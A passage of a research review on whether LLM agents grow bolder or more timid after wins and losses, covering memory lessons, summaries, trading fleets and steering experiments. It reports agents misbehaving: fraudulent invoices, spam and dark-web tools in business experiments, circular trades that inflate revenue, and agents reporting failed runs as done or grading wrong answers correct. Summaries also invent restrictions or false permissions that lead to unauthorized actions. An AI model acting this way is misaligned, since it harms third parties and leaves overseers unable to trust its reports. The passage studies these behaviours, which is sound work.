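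The closest experiments suggest that the effect could be large. Sinha and colleagues gave models an error-free record but measured only accuracy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study by Liu and colleagues of repeated games in which players can cooperate or cheat. Replacing most of an 80-round record with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation rate from 7% to 97%. They also describe a study in which Chen and colleagues gave models identical wrong claims, presented either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were not presented as the model's own thought. So even before any winning streak, a model may check its own earlier work less than it would check the same work from someone else.

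Data from the contract experiment could already answer part of the question. Of its 512 orders, 16 open with five solvable jobs and 16 with five unsolvable ones, but the published averages for each job combine all the orders. Comparing the two groups' sixth decisions at the same stated chance of success would show whether the two records lead a model to accept different risks. The groups would also have different balances, so a full test would have to reset the balance before the sixth job.

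## Can saved lessons carry luck into later sessions?

Saved lessons can carry bad luck into later sessions, at least with some models. In one large experiment, a reliable tool failed by chance, and the lessons some models wrote about that failure led them to pick a less reliable tool in the next session. Lucky successes had almost no such effect. However, the experiment tested which tool agents chose, not how much risk they would accept.

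An agent that reads a saved lesson in a later session may not see the run that produced it, so it can't easily tell whether the lesson rests on fifty results or on one.

### How a result becomes a rule

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system in which the model first judges whether its run succeeded. After a success, the system prompts the model to explain why the run worked and to extract useful strategies. After a failure, it prompts the model to work out what went wrong and how to prevent it. Either way, the model writes up to three short notes. For each new task, the system finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their notes to the model's instructions.

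The system makes agents better at their work. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.8% of a set of web tasks with it and 40.5% without any memory. Including lessons from failures helped. On the shopping tasks in that set, the agent completed 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

Outcome bias can enter when the agent gets different instructions after a failure than after a success. Suppose an agent picks the supplier with the best delivery record, and the truck breaks down. The choice was sound, but the agent gets an instruction written as if there were a mistake to prevent, and it may save a lesson to avoid this supplier. This could make the hot-stove effect last, because the agent would keep avoiding a good option long after the bad result had left its context.

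### When a good tool fails by chance

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task has two tools that do the same job at the same cost. A log of several hundred runs shows that one tool succeeds 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In one sample task, the better tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's rate only to 83.8%, so an agent that trusts the log should keep using that tool.

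For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run, choosing the tool and the result. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using lightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank. A new session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and one memory note, and named the tool it would call first. The note was sometimes the lesson and sometimes an irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before running the experiment, which collected 90,084 answers from 11 models.

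The table shows how often the models picked the worse tool after a previous run with the better one:

| Previous run with the better tool | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Difference | 11.5 points | 0.3 points |

The news of a failure might make a model switch tools even without a lesson. The irrelevant note measures that effect, which is 0.3 points. Subtracting it gives the extra effect of the lesson:

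(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The lesson misled the models only when they had also heard about the failure. They picked the worse tool 0.2% of the time when they read the same lesson after hearing that the better tool had succeeded, and 0.4% of the time when they heard about the failure but read a lesson written from a success. The lesson may therefore work partly by mentioning the failure a second time. Nakayashiki suggests checking this with a note that reports the failure but gives no advice.

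This limits the average damage. If the better tool fails in 15% of runs and the lesson misleads the agent only right after a failure, the agent will pick the worse tool in fewer than 2% of all runs.

### Who switched, and why

In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the others. Without the statement, a model could reasonably suspect that a tool that failed last time is still broken, so only the 4.2-point effect is clearly an error. Still, the lesson gave the model no new evidence about the tools, so it shouldn't have changed the choice in either case.

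Some of the lessons that misled models were sensible. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other one in the same run. In the next session, the model applied this advice to its first choice in a new run, before anything had gone wrong. Grok 4.7 wrote a lesson that looks more like outcome bias. It warned against choosing a tool by long-run averages alone, although in that task the averages were the best information available. Nakayashiki didn't measure how common either kind of lesson was.

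The models differed widely in how often they picked the worse tool after reading a lesson they had saved from a chance failure. Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, compared with 13 of 256 tasks (5.1%) for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8 (3.1%) for GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 described the failure as normal variation and advised keeping the more reliable tool. Each model read only its own lessons, so we can't tell whether the unaffected models write better lessons or are better at ignoring bad ones.

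How well a model resisted bad instructions didn't predict how well it resisted its own lessons. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost always ignored a planted note with an unexplained instruction to use the worse tool. But both switched tools in more than 10% of tasks after reading lessons they had written about a chance failure.

### Lucky successes

Nakayashiki ran the same comparison for previous runs that had used the worse tool. After a lucky success, the models picked that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. After a failure, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The effect of the lesson was therefore

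(0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 percentage points,

with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5. So the experiment shows failures misleading agents and gives no sign that lucky wins do, at least on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be an exception, since it picked the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks after reading about a lucky success, and in none with the irrelevant note.

The instructions could explain the asymmetry. ReasoningBank's instruction for failures has the model give ways to prevent or recover from the failure, which makes it more likely to suggest a different action. A success gives the model less reason to contradict the log. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

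The narrow interval makes it unlikely that lucky wins have a large effect on these models in this setting. But each model read only one lesson, once, alongside a reliable log. An agent with fifty lessons about its successes and no log might behave differently. The experiment also couldn't detect overconfidence after a success with the better tool, because the models were already picking that tool 99.9% of the time.

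More importantly for drift, one tool was simply better than the other, so agents never had to choose between a higher reward and less uncertainty. An agent could pick the better tool every time and still double its stakes after a win. The experiment therefore shows that luck can distort an agent's choice of method, but not whether lessons make the agent bolder or more timid.

### Changing the instruction

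Nakayashiki tried two changes to how models write lessons. The first adds three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions, which tell the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, say that a single outcome proves little, and allow the model to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second uses the same instruction for successes and failures, and lets the model say that nothing needs to change.

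The table shows how often models picked the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one. It lists the six models with a clear effect:

| Model | Original instructions | Three sentences added | One instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
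| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The single instruction did better overall, but neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. We also can't tell which part of the second change helped, because it merged the instructions and also offered the option of changing nothing.

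Both changes might lead a model to keep using a broken tool for too long, because it has learned to discount single failures. This experiment couldn't test for that, since every failure in it was temporary and unrelated to what happened in the next run.

### Failures saved as successes

An agent's memory can also record failures as wins. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models grade their own factual answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. An agent that stores these grades will later treat many of its mistakes as good examples.

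The problem can feed on itself. Asadolahi and colleagues studied an agent that answers questions by writing database queries and looks up its four most similar past attempts each time. Let p be the share of its approved memories that are wrong. They estimated that its error rate e rises with p:

e = 0.32 + 0.38p.

The agent approved 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. The share of wrong answers among newly approved memories is therefore

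0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)).

If bad memories did no harm, e would stay at 0.32 and 28% of the agent's memories would be wrong. When bad memories lead to more bad ones, the model predicts that this share settles at about 45%, where new memories are wrong as often as old ones. The actual share was 42%. This is a fairly weak test of the model, because the estimates came from the same agent.

Regrading the memories with a stronger model helped little, because its mistakes tended to overlap with those in the original grades. Grading them with evidence from outside the model worked better. For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues marked down saved queries that crashed, returned nothing when the question expected an answer, or searched for a name the question never mentioned. The agent then answered 56.9% of 1,534 questions correctly, versus 54.0% with uncorrected memory and 52.4% with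 no memory.

They measured accuracy, not boldness, but inflated grades could easily lead to bigger bets. At the approval rates above, an agent that is right 54% of the time would record a success rate of about 84%. If it used that figure to size even-money bets by Kelly's rule, it would stake 67% of its balance instead of 8%. It would bet more because it overestimated its odds, with no change in its appetite for risk.

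Old successes can mislead an agent too. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience of a tool was out of date. In one setting, 184 runs used the old method without checking the result, and all but one failed. Another 97 used it but read the result back, and 94 succeeded. With complete documentation available, the agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs. An agent that wrote its lessons from such reports would save nearly all of these failures as wins.

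### When a summary replaces the record

An agent's record can also change during a run, when a summary replaces the full context. The agent could become bolder if the summary leaves out losses, or more timid if it exaggerates them. Researchers have found both kinds of error in summaries but haven't measured their effect on risk appetite.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that summaries led agents to answer more often but less accurately. In 7 of 15 failed cases checked, the summaries left out important information about approaches that had already failed. The sample is very small, but together these findings are what we would expect if forgetting failures makes an agent overconfident.

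Summaries may also keep agents going longer. In *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), the coding model Qwen3-Coder took 15% more steps with summaries than with its full record, but Gemini 2.5 Flash took only 4% more. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop, but they did not test this.

Warnings seem to be especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined real coding sessions.

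This 2026 paper found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

Summaries can also turn a setback into a false rule. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open models by having them write summaries that a new session used to continue the task. In one case, the system refused a model's request to publish to the wrong place. The model then wrote that publishing needed approval, although the correct destination needed none. On new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained an invented restriction, and most of these followed a refusal.

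False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%, but they seem to have done more harm. Some summaries did not mention that a manager had withdrawn an approval. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral text, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Removing the invented restrictions had no reliable effect on how often the agent asked for confirmation in the new session.

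An agent can do better with less in its context. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent fully completed 91.6% of its expense reports with a summary and its last five tool calls, but only 71.0% with the full record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces most information loss to summaries of earlier summaries. Writing each new summary from the original record removed that loss, so an agent can work from a short context as long as the full record is stored elsewhere.

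## What have agents done over weeks and months of wins and losses?

The longest record of agents trading for their users shows no large effect of recent results on how much the agents borrowed to trade. It can't rule out a small effect, and it provides little evidence about agents that set their own limits. In simulated markets, agents seem to react to past results, mainly by holding on to shares that have lost value.

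### Two trading fleets

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents that traded cryptocurrencies. The first ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and an agent running the model Qwen3-235B traded each one. The second ran for 69 days from June to August. It had 500 to 599 agents, about 100 of them active at any time, and they mostly traded with pretend money at live prices. In both fleets, users set five sliders, including one for risk tolerance, and could describe a strategy in words.

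Most of the agents lost money, so they had plenty of losses to react to. The median vault in the first fleet ended with about half of its starting value, and 16% made a profit. Fees alone could cause losses this large, so the losses aren't evidence of reckless betting. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that swapped its whole balance 30 times would lose half of it even if prices never moved. In the second fleet, 15% of the agents active in the final week were ahead for that week.

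The figures on risk come from the second fleet, whose agents could use leverage to take positions larger than the money they put up. At 5 times leverage, $1,000 controls a $5,000 position. If the price moves almost 20% against the agent, the $1,000 is gone and the exchange closes the position, which traders call a liquidation.

Each step up on the user's five-level risk slider raised an agent's leverage by 0.425 on average, or about 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. When users named a leverage in their written strategy, agents mostly stayed close to it. Stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation. Barton and colleagues say that nothing else they measured, including recent profit and loss, had a comparable effect on the size of agents' bets.

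Danger in the market didn't change leverage either. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving in the 24 hours before the trade:

| Market | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% |
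| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% |

The same leverage is much riskier in a volatile market. If hourly moves are independent, a 20% fall is about 13 times the typical daily move in the calmest group but only 2.3 times in the most volatile. The agents tended to take larger positions in more volatile markets, whereas a cautious trader would take smaller ones.

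Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Of the 205, 128 belonged to momentum agents, which buy whatever has been rising, with their trading-frequency slider set to maximum. These agents held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with just over 1% of everyone else's. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

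### Why a small drift could still be there

These results count against a large drift in risk-taking in this fleet. If losing had made the agents much bolder or much more timid, their recent wins and losses should have predicted their leverage about as well as the slider did. The concentration of liquidations is also evidence against a large drift, since one can identify the agents that took the worst risks from their users' settings, without knowing whether they had been winning.

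A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Barton and colleagues give no figure for the effect of recent results and say only that it wasn't comparable. A rise in an agent's leverage from 5 to 5.3 after a bad week would be small next to the slider's range of 1.7, but it could still matter if it happened after every bad week. Opposite reactions could also cancel out, for example if some agents took more risk after losses while others took less. The flat median in the table is especially uninformative about this, because it stays at 5 as long as more than half of the positions use exactly 5 times leverage, whatever leverage the others use.

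Drift could also explain some of the variation in leverage. If stable differences between agents account for 60% of that variation, the other 40% comes from individual agents changing their leverage over time.

Leverage is also only one way to take risk. An agent can keep its leverage at 5x and put up $2,000 instead of $1,000, which doubles the share of its account at stake, or it can move to more volatile coins. An agent that did either after a run of losses would have become bolder without changing its leverage.

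Users can also make the effect of losses harder to identify. If an owner turns up the risk slider after a bad week, the agent's leverage will seem to depend on its settings, even though the losses caused the change. In that case, the owner's risk appetite has changed, and the agent is following instructions.

The results may not carry over to agents that set their own limits. In the slot-machine experiments by Lee and colleagues, models went broke far more often when they could choose a new bet every round than when they had to pick one bet for the whole game. A slider that largely fixes an agent's leverage may leave it little room to become bolder or more timid.

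But Barton and colleagues found that written strategies routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider in the second fleet. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had already deleted, and it still cited that strategy three weeks later. Old text can evidently influence an agent for weeks, and a record of old losses might do the same. Agents that wrote to memory more often also tended to earn less, though the correlation was weak (−0.20) and could just mean that losing agents had more to write about.

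Random variation makes small effects harder to find. Barton and colleagues replayed recorded trading situations three times each, without the option of staying out of the market. Between replays, two Qwen models, including the one that ran most of the second fleet, changed which coin they traded or whether they bet on a rise or a fall in about 90% to 95% of the situations. Claude Fable 5 did so in 35%. A Qwen agent's switch to a different coin after a loss is therefore almost no evidence that the loss caused it, because the agent would probably have switched anyway.

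Barton and colleagues built both platforms, and their laboratory makes the kind of software that surrounds a model. Their main conclusion, that this software shapes behaviour more than the model's own reasoning, therefore suits their interests. But they report plainly that the second fleet lost money, and they have retracted three of their earlier findings.

Public trading contests provide even less evidence about drift. In Alpha Arena, the best known, six models each traded $10,000 of real money. As Barton and colleagues point out, the contest publishes profits and losses but not details of the software around the models. It also ran only one copy of each model, so if a model traded more boldly after a good week, an observer couldn't compare it with a copy that had a worse week.

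### Holding on to losing shares

The clearest sign that agents react to their own past results comes from a simulated stock market. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran markets with either 20 copies of one model or 24 agents split between two models, using 14 models in all. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds. Cash earned 5% interest per round. Each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability, an average of 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout.

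Agents were more likely to sell shares when the price was above what they had paid. This is the disposition effect, the tendency of human investors to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long.

Holding a losing share is a decision to keep gambling. Suppose two agents have the same cash and the same forecasts, and each owns one share of the same stock, now priced at 12. The first agent paid 10 and the second paid 15. Each can take 12 in cash or keep a share whose future price is uncertain. If the first sells and the second holds, the second has accepted a gamble that the first turned down, even though they differ only in their past results. The disposition effect is therefore a form of taking more risk after a loss and less after a gain. It also resembles Imas's finding that people take more risk while a loss is still on paper, since selling the share would make the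 loss final.

The evidence for the effect in agents has a weakness, though. Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the first four shares at 14. An agent that had bought no others had a gain only when the price was above 14, and the shares were then overpriced, so selling was right.

Ouyang and Sui found that the effect remained after they controlled for each agent's average price forecast. That control isn't enough on its own, because whether an agent should sell also depends on the current price. Suppose two agents both forecast a price of 16. The one that can sell at 20 should sell, and the one that can buy at 12 should buy. The first is also more likely to have a gain, so winners would tend to sell even if neither agent's decision depended on what it had paid. A more convincing test would compare agents that had paid different prices but were in the same market and round.

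The agents also expected recent price movements to continue. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds was about 6 points higher. This resembles the belief that a player has a hot hand. A rising price gives an agent a gain, which makes it more likely to sell (the disposition effect), but it also raises the agent's forecast, which makes it more likely to buy. Someone who saw only the trades could easily mistake a change in forecasts for a change in risk appetite.

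Barton and colleagues saw the same trend-following in real markets. Agents in their second fleet opened positions in coins that had just risen by more than 0.75% in an hour about two and a half times as often as such coins were available. On average, the prices of these coins didn't keep rising afterwards.

It is less clear whether that fleet also sold its winners early. About 43% of its positions were up by 3% or more at some point in the 24 hours after the agent opened them, yet about half of these closed at a loss. The agents appear to have held winners until the gain was gone, which is the opposite of the disposition effect. But the typical position in a later sample lasted only about two hours, so some of the gains may have come after the agent had sold, in which case it sold too early.

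Ouyang and Sui report the disposition effect in every model they tested, though the models differed greatly in other ways. Markets run by GPT-4o mini produced large price bubbles, while prices in those run by DeepSeek V3 stayed almost exactly at the true value of 14. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones that calculate a share's value from its payments might be less influenced by what they paid for it.

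### Staying with a losing style

An agent can also hold on to a losing method. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had 32 agents trade five large American stocks at real 2024 prices. Each agent traded on either price trends or company accounts, and could switch to the other style every ten trading days. The instructions described half of the agents as averse to losses and were neutral on that point for the other half.

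In all four models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B, the loss-averse agents scored higher than neutral ones on a measure of staying with their style after their returns fell. A randomly chosen loss-averse agent outscored a randomly chosen neutral one 76% to 84% of the time, depending on the model.

So a description of an agent's personality can make it stick with a method that has been losing, but this doesn't show that agents do so without such a description. Li and colleagues also ran agents without personality instructions, but they split those agents randomly into two groups, so they could learn only whether the two groups differed.

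The measure is imperfect too. It averages how far returns fell before each decision to stay, so two agents that never switch styles can score differently even if neither reacts to its returns. An agent whose returns alternate between 5% and zero would score 2.5, while one whose returns alternate between 1% and zero would score 0.5. Staying with a losing style also isn't clearly bolder than leaving it, since neither trading style is necessarily riskier.

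Before each decision, the agents saw what the other style would have earned. This part of the design is worth copying because the hot-stove effect arises when agents don't see the results of the options they avoid. However, when Li and colleagues instructed agents to care about the comparison, the instruction made a detectable difference in only one of the four models.

### Businesses in the red

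Trading agents can react to a loss only with another trade, but an agent that runs a business has more options, some of them illegal. In *Claude Coke*, a position paper for the AI conference NeurIPS, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a business they run starts losing money.

Hollbeck and colleagues did their work in three stages. In the first, agents ran businesses in a simulated supply chain, where ordinary failures of coordination put many of them out of business. In the second, the researchers looked at which tools the agents called to make the money back. In the third, they tested how readily agents with a browser complete an illicit transaction when the page hides that it is illicit. They conclude that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them. They also found that the available ways to recover were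 often harmful, such as activities on the dark web. In December 2026 they repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, including two that had lost their built-in tendency to refuse harmful requests.

This reaction is more worrying than a larger bet, but it may not be a drift in risk appetite. A business that is nearly out of money has a reason to gamble even if it has never lost anything. Suppose it has $100 left and can make a deal with a 20% chance of gaining $1,000 and an 80% chance of losing $500. The deal loses $200 on average. But if creditors bear any loss beyond the business's $100, the business gains $120 on average. Only a history swap, which compares this business with one that started with $100, would isolate the effect of past losses.

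The choice of a harmful tool also doesn't measure risk appetite directly. An agent might turn to fraud because it has become willing to gamble, or because it thinks fraud is certain to make money.

Agents also misbehave without any clear history of losses. *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, had six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated its revenue or profit. The trades needed the other party's agreement, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. These two models were by far the highest earners in the benchmark, so poor results probably don't explain the scheme, and a demanding target may be enough to prompt one.

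One anecdote of escalation after a setback comes from Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices, billing strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done.

But setbacks don't clearly explain how the other agents in that test behaved. None of the seven earned anything, and most reacted by doing very little. Almost all slept for most of the 72 hours, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and spammed them, apparently without a comparable setback. The test had only one agent per model, so we can't tell whether Qwen would have sent false invoices even if its emails had kept going through.

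A reaction to poor results may also be too brief to count as drift. In 2025, a Claude model ran a small, money-losing shop whose customers were mostly Anthropic employees. After they questioned its generous discounts, the model announced a plan to stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

### Projections of drift

Some of the most specific figures on how agents change over long periods come from a simulation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that drift appears after a median of 73 interactions and that the share of tasks completed falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. Rath simulated 847 workflows, modelling the behaviour of systems built on GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, and generated the labels for correct and incorrect answers as part of the simulation. The results therefore depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't show how often real agents drift.

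Some of the results are also partly true by definition. In Rath's simulation, drifted systems needed about three times as many human interventions as stable ones. But a system counts as drifted when it scores below 0.70 on a stability index, and that index is partly based on how often a human has to step in.

None of the index's 12 components measures risk-taking. Rath's closest illustration is a financial agent whose reports gradually shift from stressing risks to stressing opportunities. An agent could change the tone of its reports in this way without risking more money.

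## What inside a model could carry the effect?

Researchers have found internal activity that changes how much a model bets, and other activity that rises when a model keeps failing. Nobody seems to have connected the two by tracing how a real winning or losing streak changes a model's internal activity and, through it, the risks the model takes. So the evidence is more useful for identifying possible explanations than for choosing between them.

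### Three possible causes

The simplest explanation is that the model learns from its record. After some wins, it estimates that its odds of winning are higher and bets more, which wouldn't count as drift.

Another explanation extends Sinha and colleagues' account of self-conditioning, in which a model continues a text in the most likely way. A record of losses reads like the middle of a story about a gambler in trouble. The gambler in such stories often doubles the stake, so a model that continues the story may do the same.

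Wins and losses may also activate internal states that resemble emotions in how they affect behaviour, and these states may change the model's choices. We can't tell from this resemblance whether the model feels anything.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Possible cause | If the prompt states the true odds | If the same record belongs to another player | If we cancel the emotion-like activity |
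|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns about the odds | The effect disappears | The effect stays | The effect stays |
| The model continues a winner's or loser's story | The effect can stay | The effect weakens | The effect mostly stays |
| Emotion-like states change the choice | The effect can stay | The effect probably weakens | The effect disappears |

These predictions are rough. A model might learn about its own skill, and then another player's record would affect it less. The last two explanations can also both be true, since a model might portray a losing character partly through emotion-like states.

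In the casino experiments by Schubert and colleagues, Claude v1.3 weighed good and bad results more evenly when the record was presented as someone else's play. Learning about the machines doesn't predict this difference. There is also some evidence against simple imitation. Lee and colleagues showed models an example game in which the player kept raising the bet, and bankruptcies rose in only one of six combinations of commercial model and betting rule. This test is weak, though, because a model may treat an example differently from its own record.

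### Reading a direction and steering along it

As a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Suppose we want to know whether those numbers reflect that a loss has been settled. We give the model many texts about settled losses and matching texts about open ones, average the numbers for each group, and subtract:

v = average(settled) − average(open).

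The result, v, is called a direction. To read it in a new text, we take the model's activity h and calculate how far it lies towards the settled end:

reading = (h · v) / |v|.

Steering means adding some amount s of the direction while the model works, to see whether its answer changes:

new h = h + s × v / |v|.

Steering is the stronger test because a reading can predict behaviour without causing it. A fuel gauge predicts when a car will stop, but moving the needle by hand won't keep the car going. However, a failed steering attempt may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer or strength, and any large push can disturb a model's answers. Good experiments therefore compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same size.

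### Open and settled losses

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested 25 language models for Imas's realization effect, in which people take more risk after open losses and less after settled ones. The models read short descriptions of a past gain or loss, in 11 versions, then named a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5, giving about 54,000 answers in total.

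The models reacted to the descriptions but did not follow the human pattern. They wagered more after large open losses, as people do, but less after small open losses. They also wagered more after larger settled losses than after a small one, which Walsh and Barkett describe as the opposite of what people do.

That last comparison is weaker than it sounds. Imas compared people's stakes before and after they settled a loss, whereas Walsh and Barkett compared large settled losses with a small one. Suppose a model would wager 100 francs with no loss, 40 after a small settled loss and 60 after a large one. Walsh and Barkett's comparison would count this as a raised wager, even though both losses made the model more cautious. The averages also combine 25 models, which may have reacted differently.

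Walsh and Barkett then found that the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, distinguishes open outcomes from settled ones. They built a direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of texts, each with an open and a settled version. The settled version had the higher reading along this direction in 91% of another 756 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment, the figure was 81%.

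Gemma also bet 84 francs more on average when the reading was one standard deviation higher. But after Walsh and Barkett accounted for features of the texts, such as the subject and the sum involved, the difference shrank to 5 francs, which could easily be chance.

Steering had little effect either. The table shows how Gemma's answers changed, on average, compared with its answers to the same prompts without steering:

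| Strength of steering | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk level (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| −50 (towards open) | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 (towards settled) | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every row. The average wager rose slightly whichever way the model was steered. If the direction controlled the bet, steering one way should raise the wager and steering the other way should lower it.

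Risk levels fell as the steering moved from open towards settled, which fits the human pattern. But the changes are less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and Walsh and Barkett give no margins of error, so this may be noise.

They also asked Gemma whether each outcome was open or settled. Without steering, it was right 52% of the time, so its internal activity separated the two cases much better than its answers did. Strong steering towards "settled" raised the share of outcomes it called settled from 14% to 20%. This is only weak evidence, because some of these prompts repeated the instructions by mistake.

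The steering experiment covers only one small model, one layer, and the last position in the prompt. Steering differently might still have changed the bets.

### Directions that move the bet

Lee and colleagues did find a direction that changes bets in the slot-machine games of Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They first built a readout to predict what share of its balance the model was about to stake. The readout used 200 features at layer 22 from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. After they removed the effects of the balance and the round, the features explained 17% of the variation in Gemma and 11% in LLaMA. Steering along this readout direction did not change the bets.

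They then built a direction from the bets themselves. They scored each bet by how much larger it was than usual at the same balance and round. Then they took the average internal activity for the boldest quarter of bets and subtracted the average for the most cautious quarter. Adding this direction to the models' activity raised the stake share by more than random directions did, in both models. Removing it lowered the stake share by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in LLaMA.

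This is compatible with what Walsh and Barkett found, because one direction reflects a fact about the situation and the other reflects the model's upcoming choice. A model can represent that a loss has been settled, or which city the casino is in, without using that fact to set its bet. The readout direction in Lee and colleagues' experiment also predicted bets without changing them.

Lee and colleagues had earlier tried steering at layer 22 alone, which also failed. They then tried groups of six consecutive layers and kept the group that changed the bet most, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would elsewhere. This choice may also have favoured the direction built from bets, since the readout direction came from a layer outside that group.

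Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the same distinction more systematically. They built directions for four open models and measured how these changed the models' answers to two risk questionnaires and their play in two games, one with cards and one with a balloon that may burst. Directions built from descriptions of people, such as someone who seeks thrills, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never clearly changed play. Play changed in all 16 tests of directions built from the models' own choices, which had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

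Directions built from instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, seemed to change both. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed cues about quantity and wording, these directions kept only 32% of their effect on play, while directions built from the models' own choices kept 74%. The instruction-based directions had worked largely by making the model choose bigger numbers. Lee and colleagues' direction could also work partly through a preference for bigger numbers, though on Gemma it had some effect in games where the model picks an option instead of an amount.

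It is unclear how general these directions are. Lee and colleagues tested directions from one game in other games on Gemma, and seven of ten combinations worked as predicted, one short of the pass mark they had set in advance. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, a direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. A model may have no single direction that controls risk-taking in general, in which case an agent that becomes bolder with its trades won't necessarily become bolder about deleting files.

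None of this shows what a streak does. A direction built from bold bets should be able to change a bet regardless of what made the model bold in those bets. To explain drift, researchers would also have to show that wins or losses move the model along that direction.

### Desperation after repeated failure

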